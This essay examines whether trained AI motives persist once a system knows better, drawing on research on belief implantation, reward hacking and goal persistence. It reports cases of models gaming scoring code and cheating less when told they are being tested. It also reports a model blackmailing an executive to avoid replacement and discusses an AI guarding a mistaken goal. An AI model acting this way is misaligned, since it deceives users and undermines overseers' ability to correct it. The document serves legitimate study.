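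Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at how the improved model stored the facts. A simple classifier treated the difference between the internal patterns for a fact and its reverse like the difference between those for two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stored each fact twice, once for each direction, although the two copies might be linked in a more complicated way. If the copies are separate, correcting one could leave the other unchanged.

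Reversal is a narrow test of a model's understanding. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, used a broader one, with 75 invented but plausible news items and five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and models must then find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another reports a Morse code signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, and models must say whether we are alone in the universe. Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did well when the news was in the prompt, but badly when the researchers instead fine-tuned them on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled even with the news in the prompt.

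Both teams closed much of the gap by fine-tuning on text that a model wrote while the facts were in its prompt. The text set out the facts' consequences, or questions and answers about them. In Park and colleagues' tests, larger models trained on their own questions and answers came close to their prompted scores in mathematics and coding, but did less well on other subjects. Lampinen and colleagues' model sometimes did better after this training than with the facts in the prompt. The method resembles a Dyna agent's rehearsal, because in both cases the system already has the information but needs to work through it before it affects what is stored.

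The order of the training text also matters. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation, before the questions and answers, the models learned almost nothing. They suggest that once a model has read the news, it can predict the answers, so it makes few errors to learn from. Similarly, a cached value doesn't change when the reward matches the estimate. A model could therefore apply a fact correctly throughout a training conversation and be unable to use it in the next one. Fine-tuning also sometimes made the models worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt, although longer training often restored the ability.

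Fine-tuning does better when the new facts fit together. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with invented ones, and fine-tuned the model on 2,200 short articles about it. The model then got some reversals right. The researchers suggest that other facts in the articles let it reach the answer indirectly. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on most questions, but had little advantage when the model had to infer everything about a category from a single fact.

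### Recalled but not used

A model can state a fact perfectly and then fail to draw a simple conclusion from it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, using six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts until the models could recall at least 97 per cent of them, then asked questions that needed two facts in sequence. For example, the models learned that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The researchers then asked which drug targets the genes that embryos express. The models answered between 5 and 18 per cent of such questions correctly.

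A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal pattern for the thing the question starts from, here "embryo", from one layer into another and let the model continue. They tried every pair of layers, and the best pair raised accuracy to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its previous level, though the copying added no new information to the network. According to them, fine-tuning had stored the facts in early and late layers, but the middle layers, which combine facts, did not receive them in a usable form.

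For three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the results on the biomedical facts were as follows.

| Parameters | Recall of single facts | Questions needing two facts | Same, reasoning in writing first | Same, after copying between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| 7 billion | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |

The last column is a best case, because the researchers picked the most effective pair of layers after seeing the results. Some of the gain also comes from simply disturbing the network, since copying in a pattern from an unrelated fact raised the largest model's score to 19.4 per cent.

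This is close to informational encapsulation, though nobody divided the network into modules and the cause is different from the one Fodor described. Fine-tuning changes the weights only while the model is making errors on the training questions. Once the model can recall a fact, almost no error remains, so the fact stays where it first happened to be stored. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that made the middle layer's pattern more like a later layer's. Accuracy on two-fact questions nearly doubled in the Qwen models they tried and rose by about a fifth in the Llama models.

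Written reasoning helps for a related reason. When a model writes down a fact it has recalled, the fact becomes part of its input, and every layer can use it. The table shows that this helped larger models more. But the same instruction to reason first lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77.4 to 39.8 per cent on questions about what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

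In all these experiments, the models saw each fact in few forms unless the researchers deliberately varied it. The best evidence that models can apply facts stored in their weights across many tasks comes from much more varied training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents written as if it were true, including news articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then set tasks only indirectly related to the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The models consistently used all but the most absurd claims in practical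 tasks.

When the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, their belief in these claims fell only slightly. Most of the claims also held up through four rounds of argument with another model, and the fine-tuned model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them.

Models that had the false claim only in the prompt also used it in practical tasks, but they often gave it up under pressure. This is desirable in a unified reasoner, since the claim contradicted nearly everything else in the model. The worrying result is that, after enough varied training, a false claim can become part of what the model uses to judge new evidence, so pointing out contradictions has little effect.

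Models treated the most absurd claims inconsistently. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model behaved as if its beliefs were in separate fragments, as some philosophers think people's are. It had both laws, and which one it used depended on the kind of question.

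These tests are weak evidence about the strongest models because none of them used a current frontier system. The 2026 experiments used small open models, mostly without long reasoning before the answer. Dai and colleagues found that the gap remained at every size they tried, so size alone may not close it. Long written reasoning probably helps more than size, and an agent with the relevant documents in its prompt may seldom have the problem. The problem would be most likely when a conclusion depends on facts that appeared only in the agent's training data, since it first has to recall them.

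Even a fact in the prompt doesn't always determine what a model does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mazes that it could see in full as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same mazes without a key.

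Keys usually matter in games, so the agent may have had a trained tendency to collect them that it only partly overrode. But it also knew the maze poorly. Arghal and colleagues used classifiers to reconstruct the agent's internal map and found that it was coarse, with only approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The agent's moves broadly fitted this map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map rather than failures to use what it knew.

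### Parts that designers keep apart

In all these cases, any separation arose unintentionally in training. Designers can also build a separation in, as Byrnes expects them to do with a hard-coded source of reward. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an architecture for autonomous AI with a cost module that scores the situations the agent predicts and stays fixed during learning. Such an agent could use everything it learned about the world to find actions that lead to better-scoring situations. But if a fact counted against the scoring itself, the agent could not act on it.

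Some designers want habits too. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built an agent called GEMS to produce believable characters for settings such as games. It has a goal-directed controller, in which a language model proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them against the current goal. It also has a habit controller, with a memory of pairs of cues and actions. Bao and colleagues collected 571 such pairs from psychological research, and each character gets a selection that suits its personality. A third part, the arbiter, picks the action with the highest total:

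U(a) = w_G Q(a) + w_H H(a)

Q(a) is the goal-directed controller's score for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. H(a) is the strength of the habit, also between 0 and 1, and is 0 for actions that are not habits. The weight on goals, w_G, is ρ(1 − F), where ρ is the character's general preference for goal-directed control. F rises with stress, mental exhaustion and mental load. The weight on habits, w_H, is 1 − w_G.

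Suppose a character with ρ at 0.7 sits down on the sofa when it should be finishing a report. Watching television scores 0.2 for the goal and is a habit of strength 0.8. Going to the desk scores 0.7 for the goal and is not a habit. If the character is calm, F is 0. Television gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38, and the desk gets 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the character goes to work. If stress raises F to 0.5, the weight on goals falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Television then gets 0.59 and the desk about 0.25, so the character watches television.

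The stressed character correctly estimates that television won't finish the report, and this estimate counts towards the total, but the habit outweighs it. Engineers put this recalcitrant motive in on purpose. New facts about television would change Q but not H, because Bao and colleagues assign each habit's strength when they create the character and do not model how habits form. In their evaluations, which included studies with 94 people, the agent's behaviour seemed more human than that of earlier agents, partly because of the habits. Like GEMS, older cognitive architectures such as Soar, which dates from the 1980s, store procedures for choosing actions quickly.

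Designers have no reason to make most agents imitate human weaknesses, but they give many of them separate parts for other reasons. GEMS uses a second model to turn the description of an action into movement. This model can produce a wide range of movements but has no information about the room, so another component has to supply key positions through a narrow channel to make the movements fit the furniture. The motion model is therefore informationally encapsulated in the strict sense, which the engineers accepted because they wanted it to be versatile.

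A memory store has a similar effect. In GEMS, a habit has no influence unless the current scene resembles its cue closely enough to pass a threshold. Likewise, in any agent that looks things up in a store, a fact affects a choice only if the search finds it. Even with every part working as designed, an office assistant built on a language model might have a note that a customer has moved and still send the invoice to the old address, because its search for "invoice" did not find the note.

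Such failures can be easier to repair than those inside a single network. An engineer can read the stored note, see that the search missed it, and change the search. Nobody designed the path between the layers of the network that learned about mecasermin, and Dai and colleagues had to copy patterns between every pair of layers to find where the fact would have been useful.

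## Trained behaviour that persists when an AI system knows better

The models that could not connect two facts about mecasermin had stored the knowledge where they could not use it. An AI system with a stubborn motive would fail differently, because it could state the fact that counts against what it is doing and would do it anyway. Researchers have reported several kinds of behaviour that look like this, but in some the system had no relevant fact to ignore, and in others it is unclear whether the fact counts against anything the system is trying to achieve.

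### Old goals in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to a goal when training moves on to another. Their agents saw a small maze as a picture and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other move carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers first trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black objects, giving 96 agents with two stages of training.

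To measure the agents' learned preferences, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours and shapes it had never seen. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs and counted how often the agent reached each object first. From these counts they calculated a score for every object with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although the training objective did not require this.

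An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher at the end than they did for comparable agents that had never trained on them.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the value of the current goal to a target and then stops. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's two features changes by this rule:

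new value = old value + (T − V) / 2

Suppose that the target value is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on blue diamonds raises blue and diamond to 2 each, and training on red crosses then raises red and cross to 2 each. Blue and diamond stay at 2 because no blue diamond appears in the second stage, so the agent never loses anything by preferring one.

If the second goal is a red diamond, it starts with a value of 2, because the agent already values diamonds. Training has to add only 2 more, so diamond rises to 3 and red to 1. The red diamond is now worth 4 and the blue diamond 5, so this agent would prefer the blue diamond, even though it was last rewarded for that object in the previous stage. The real agents showed the two effects behind this result. When the two goals shared a feature, the value of that feature grew, and the new feature gained much less value than it did in agents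 whose goals had nothing in common.

The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87 per cent for a version that used both stages but not their order.

These agents did not know better, because they saw only a picture of the maze and could not be told that blue diamonds no longer mattered. No reward in the test mazes made one object the right choice either. Their old values lasted because the second stage of training did not change them. According to Brown and Young's equations, training would lower an old value if the old object stayed in the maze as a useless distractor and the agent sometimes went to it.

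The experiment used one kind of network, one training method and one random start for each agent. But developers also train language models in stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. If language models behave like the maze agents, a later stage would often add to the earlier values without replacing them.

### Cheating that o3 disowned

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, what it thought of its own behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes many cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program it wrote searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already worked out, and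 returned that. The program also switched off the mechanism that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no all 10 times. On a different task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

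The finding is narrower than it may sound. The ten denials concerned one plan, and on some other tasks o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted. It cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but the rate was more than 43 times higher on a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. METR also thought o3 could probably tell that the scientists were invented.

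Still, o3 got no reward for a high score in METR's tests, just as the heavily trained rats got no pellets in the final test. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 learned to do in training, where such tricks presumably did earn reward.

OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, but later models also cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their developers and users did not intend. In one, the model had to summarise several documents, but one file was empty and the checking program looked only at the format of the answers. In another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 exploited them most often and the two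 Claude models least often.

They then compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first after reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. This training raised the rate of cheating by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, so the effect was strongest where the tests were most like the training.

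Instructions worked better here than they had on o3. When told not to use the particular exploit in each setting, every model cheated less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated to begin with. Cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. But someone using a model for real work would not usually know which exploits to forbid.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried harder to stop the cheating with prompts alone. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. The rate of cheating was 33.0 per cent with no warning and 8.5 per cent with the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models.

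The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better on at least one test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026, from 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring system or cross a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. All of these companies use reinforcement learning, so training by reward does not inevitably lead to cheating on this scale.

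A low rate of cheating can also depend on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that had a flawed scoring program but was not designed as a trap. peralice did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative.

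### Habit, goal or exemption

Cheating of this kind could be a trained habit, which the model follows whether or not it serves any of its goals. The model could also have a goal its users did not intend, such as getting a high score. In that case o3's answer to METR was not evidence against its motive, because a model that wants a high score can know that the user wanted something else. Or the model could care about following the rules but think they don't apply to a test, much as a chess player sees nothing dishonest in setting a trap. Only a habit would clearly be recalcitrant. A model with an unintended goal has a motive that is consistent with what it knows, and a model that thinks it is exempt has a mistaken belief that a fact could correct.

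The best evidence for habit is that cheating increases with reinforcement learning, especially in the kind of task used for training. METR also found that, in one programming task, o3 often assumed somebody had left the solutions within reach and wrote code to fetch them, although they did not exist. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that many models that cheated on its cybersecurity tests did not discuss the cheating at all in their written reasoning.

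But some cheating depends on what the model believes about its situation, which a simple habit would not. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated more or less often depending on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. Fable 5.2 also changed its behaviour when it learned that the test measured behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. If the cheating were an impulse that more reasoning could catch, the rate should have fallen.

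Kouremetis found that, as the prompts became stricter, cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test. One would expect this shift from an agent that wants the answer and finds one route closed. But his figures combine 22 models, so web searches may simply have been easier to deter than probing.

A simple aversion to hard work does not explain the pattern well. The LessWrong post *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* tested the open model Qwen-3-Coder-30B on a programming job with 10, 51 or 258 errors to clear, with 100 runs at each level. Workarounds occurred in 25, 33 and 22 runs respectively, so a harder-looking job did not reliably produce more cheating. On the two longer jobs, however, fewer runs submitted anything, and none of the submissions was honest.

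Some evidence suggests that models regard certain exploits as fair. When AISI asked models about cheating it had detected, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an analysis in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often one that framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These rationales could be sincere, or they could be excuses for what the models were going to do anyway.

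Two findings are harder to explain as honest misunderstandings. AISI saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it. MIRI notes that models sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat while ignoring it. These are the closest parallels to the smoker who lights a cigarette after judging that it is not worth having. But even here, the model may have concluded that the action was cheating and had only a weak motive not to cheat.

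An experiment modelled on the work on rats could separate the three readings. The tasks should be easy for the model to solve honestly, so that it has no need to cheat, and should offer a shortcut it is known to take. One group of runs would use the ordinary prompt. In a second, the prompt would add that nobody will use the score and that a customer will run the code, which makes the score worthless, like the rats' pellets. In a third, the score would still count, and the person who set the task would confirm that the rule against shortcuts covers this test. No prompt should mention monitoring, because peralice's added line could have worked either by reminding the model of the rules or by warning it that someone was watching.

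| If the cheating is | When the score is worthless | When the rule clearly covers the test |
|---|---|---|
| a trained habit | it continues | it continues |
| a means to a high score | it falls | it continues |
| based on a belief that tests are exempt | it falls | it falls |

The researchers would also have to check that the model believed the prompt. They could ask separate copies whether the score mattered and whether the rule applied, since asking the same copy might change what it did next. If the model doubted that the score was worthless, its cheating would not be evidence of habit, just as the behaviour of students who did not really devalue a reward was not evidence of habit in people. With 100 runs at each level, the Qwen study could have detected a difference of about 19 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 400 runs per group.

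Fable 5.1 might cheat largely from habit and DeepSeek v4 Pro largely for the score. A single model could also do both, in which case its cheating would fall only partly when the score became worthless, and the remaining cheating would be a measure of the habit.

### The goblins

A clear example of a trained habit in language models is the tendency of OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

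OpenAI had used a reward for playful, enthusiastic answers to train the Nerdy personality. The reward also had an effect nobody intended. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets OpenAI's staff examined, it tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them over other answers to the same problem.

The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse. Developers often train a model further on its own answers, so an answer that mentioned a goblin could teach the model to mention goblins again. OpenAI found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with answers that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

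OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward for mentioning creatures, and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to keep goblins out of its answers. The company also published a command that removes this instruction for users who want goblins, but it gave no figures on how well the instruction worked. Those figures would have helped measure how far an instruction can override a trained habit.

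The goblins fit caching better than anything else in this section, because the models learned to produce a word without any record of why it had been worth producing. But they are a weak example of a motive, because a goblin metaphor does not serve a goal and OpenAI does not report whether its models judged the creatures out of place. The case is better evidence for how a habit arises. A reward applied to one personality also changed the others, so a designer can't assume that a tendency will appear only in the situation where training rewarded it.

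### Desperation without a sign of it

Even when a model writes out its reasoning first, its choice may depend on something missing from that reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while looking for internal patterns that correspond to emotions.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, on 100 different topics, about a character who felt that way. They then recorded the activity inside the network as the model read the stories. To isolate what was typical of each emotion, they averaged its activity and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The result for each emotion was a vector, a list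 of numbers that describes a direction in the network's activity.

These vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol they had taken for back pain, and only the dose varied. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it ran. They had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and gave each activity an Elo score. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time would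 be chosen about 77 per cent of the time against the same alternative after a 212-point rise.

Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. The assistant learns that another AI is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

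Another test used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests, and subsided when the trick worked. Across a set of similar tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

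When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by the same amount, but in some cases the model's reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. A reader could not tell from that text what had led the model to cheat. Neither could the model, if it relied on its written reasoning to find out, so it could not discount the pressure as a tired person might by putting off a decision until morning.

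The parallel with fear of flying is weaker than it looks. Changing a single number in the prompt altered the vectors, so they are evidently not encapsulated from what the model knows. The researchers did the steering by changing the network directly, not by changing what the model knew. It is also unclear whether the vectors would stay active once the model had a good reason to calm down. A test would be to tell the model, after several failures, that nothing depended on passing the tests, and see whether "desperate" and the cheating both subsided. Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood, so a fear that lasted a whole flight would need the text to keep setting it off.

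The origin of the vectors bears on McCarthy's view that designers could simply leave human emotions out of a machine. Anthropic concludes that Claude learned most of these patterns from human writing during its first stage of training, because a system that represents anger can more easily predict what an angry customer will write next. Later training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" patterns active more often and the "enthusiastic" ones less often. The company stresses that none of this shows the model feels anything.

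### Sticking with a poor goal

People often persist with a project after it has stopped being worthwhile, because of what they have already put into it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested whether language models do the same. They used a game from an earlier study of people, in which the player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. Each turn, the game offers some number of each animal, and the player takes one kind. Taking the same kind as before adds to the net, but switching kinds empties it first. The numbers offered change gradually and sometimes jump, so it is often better to abandon a half-full net of crabs and start on octopuses.

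The researchers measured persistence by how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to carry on. This figure is 0 for a perfect player but averaged 3.17 for people, so they carried on well past the point where they should have stopped.

| Player | Average persistence | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
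| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely for the researchers to calculate its figure. It kept to its first animal throughout 30 of 40 runs and switched once in each of the other 10.

Catching crabs was only a means to a full net, and the models saw the offers on every turn. If the third premise is true, a unified reasoner should drop such an instrumental goal when the offers make it a poor means, but several models did so too late or hardly ever. However, the researchers did not ask the models whether they thought switching would be better. Claude may have wrongly judged that staying with its first animal was best, which would be a mistake about means and not a stubborn motive. The persistence also might not come from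 anything specific to the model, since its training text describes many people who refuse to give up.

In the main experiment, which used a different game, players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. GPT-5 repeated its previous choice 99 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. While players could choose, GPT-5 was right 95 per cent of the time and people 40 per cent. In a surprise test on all the potions, GPT-5 was right only 28 per cent of the time, because it had mostly kept making one it already knew. People were right 64 per cent of the time in the test.

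That could be a sensible choice for a player who expects no test. The newer GPT-5.4's behaviour is harder to defend. When the researchers let it play the original game on a web page, as a person would, it tended to repeat the same potion and the same ingredients whether or not they had worked. They tested only one model this way, and difficulty using the page may partly explain the result. When other models reasoned step by step before each choice, their scores improved, but most of their differences from people remained.

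### Reasons given during training

These cases suggest that training can leave behind behaviour that facts do not easily change. Other research suggests that what a model understands while it is learning affects which behaviour it ends up with. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack during realistic training also became more likely to behave badly in other ways, such as sabotaging code or undermining oversight. When the researchers told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but showed much less of the other bad behaviour.

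Other researchers call this inoculation prompting. The description mattered even though the models earned reward for the same tricks either way, which suggests that learning from reward does more than make rewarded actions more likely. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like a cheat in general, while one that cheats with permission learns only that cheating is allowed in that case. The motive that training produced thus depended on what the action meant in context. A cached value or trained tendency can't explain that by itself, though a network that learns this way may still end up with stale values.

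However, the inoculated model may have learned to behave well only in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common fixes of this general kind can leave bad behaviour that depends on particular cues, so that it disappears from ordinary tests but returns when the prompt resembles the training. This would be like the rats whose old behaviour returned when their surroundings changed.

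Explaining the desired behaviour seems to help as well. Anthropic tested this on two open Qwen models, using scenarios in which an AI agent has a reason to act against its users. It trained the models first on text explaining the principles behind good behaviour, then on examples of good conversations. Misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Training them instead on examples with the reasoning written out, without the explanatory text, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. Neither the explanations nor the examples alone reduced misbehaviour nearly as much as the two together.

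In a technical post on how it trains Claude, Anthropic also concludes that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that doing both works best. According to a company passage quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in a test where earlier models sometimes resorted to it, Opus 4 up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic changed several things between those models, including the variety of its training tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the explanations. The Qwen experiment isolates the effect of explanations better.

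In these studies, the researchers trained the reasons into the model's weights before or during the training that fixed the behaviour. The studies therefore support a claim about how motives form, but they don't show whether a reason can undo a motive that training has already fixed. The results on instructions in the prompt suggest that this varies a good deal from model to model.

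## Whether a unified mind would revise its final goals

If developers do build unified reasoners, the remaining premise is that new knowledge would reshape their goals. This is true of instrumental goals almost by definition. It doesn't follow for final goals, and the standard theory of rational choice gives a reason to expect that they wouldn't change.

### Trees and bees

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to have as many living trees as possible in a certain valley in ten years. It can spend its budget on planting seedlings or on fencing the existing trees against deer. Planting has a 0.8 probability of adding 1,000 trees and otherwise adds none, while fencing is certain to save 500. Like the model-based agent at the lever, the AI multiplies probabilities by utilities, so it values planting at 800 trees and fencing at 500, and decides to plant. Then it learns that a fungus in the soil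 kills most seedlings, which cuts the probability to 0.3. Planting is now worth 300 trees, so the AI immediately drops the goal of planting and fences instead, without having to see any seedlings die.

In expected-utility theory, an agent's choices depend on probabilities and utilities, and facts about the world change only the probabilities. An AI that valued a living tree at 1 before learning a new fact would still value it at 1 afterward.

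Suppose the AI learns that it has its goal by accident, because an engineer who meant to type "bees" typed "trees". It believes this and can use the fact in every choice. It could reprogram itself to care about bees, but it expects that it would then save only 100 trees, compared with 500 if it kept its current goal. Because it judges its options by how many trees they save, it keeps that goal even after taking the fact fully into account.

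This AI knows that the engineer made a mistake, but it has no recalcitrant motive, because nothing it believes counts against wanting trees. An agent can therefore be free of recalcitrant motives and still never revise a final goal.

### An agent that guards its goals

The orthogonality thesis generalises the example. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which need not include any ability to recognise what is worth wanting. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree without giving up his thesis, because the man might still predict and plan perfectly.

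An obvious objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a very intelligent agent would find out what is good and be moved to act on it. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, this objection fails. Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

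The first possibility is a problem for the view that unity would remove recalcitrant motives. An agent with an overriding desire could judge its goal bad and pursue it anyway, like a smoker who wants a cigarette he thinks is not worth having. Its motive would be recalcitrant even though its mind was unified, because the desire would outweigh the belief when the agent considered both. The second possibility is easier to reconcile with the third premise, because the agent might acquire the missing beliefs as it learned more. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that some combinations may be hard to build, so it can't settle what an AI trained on human writing would do.

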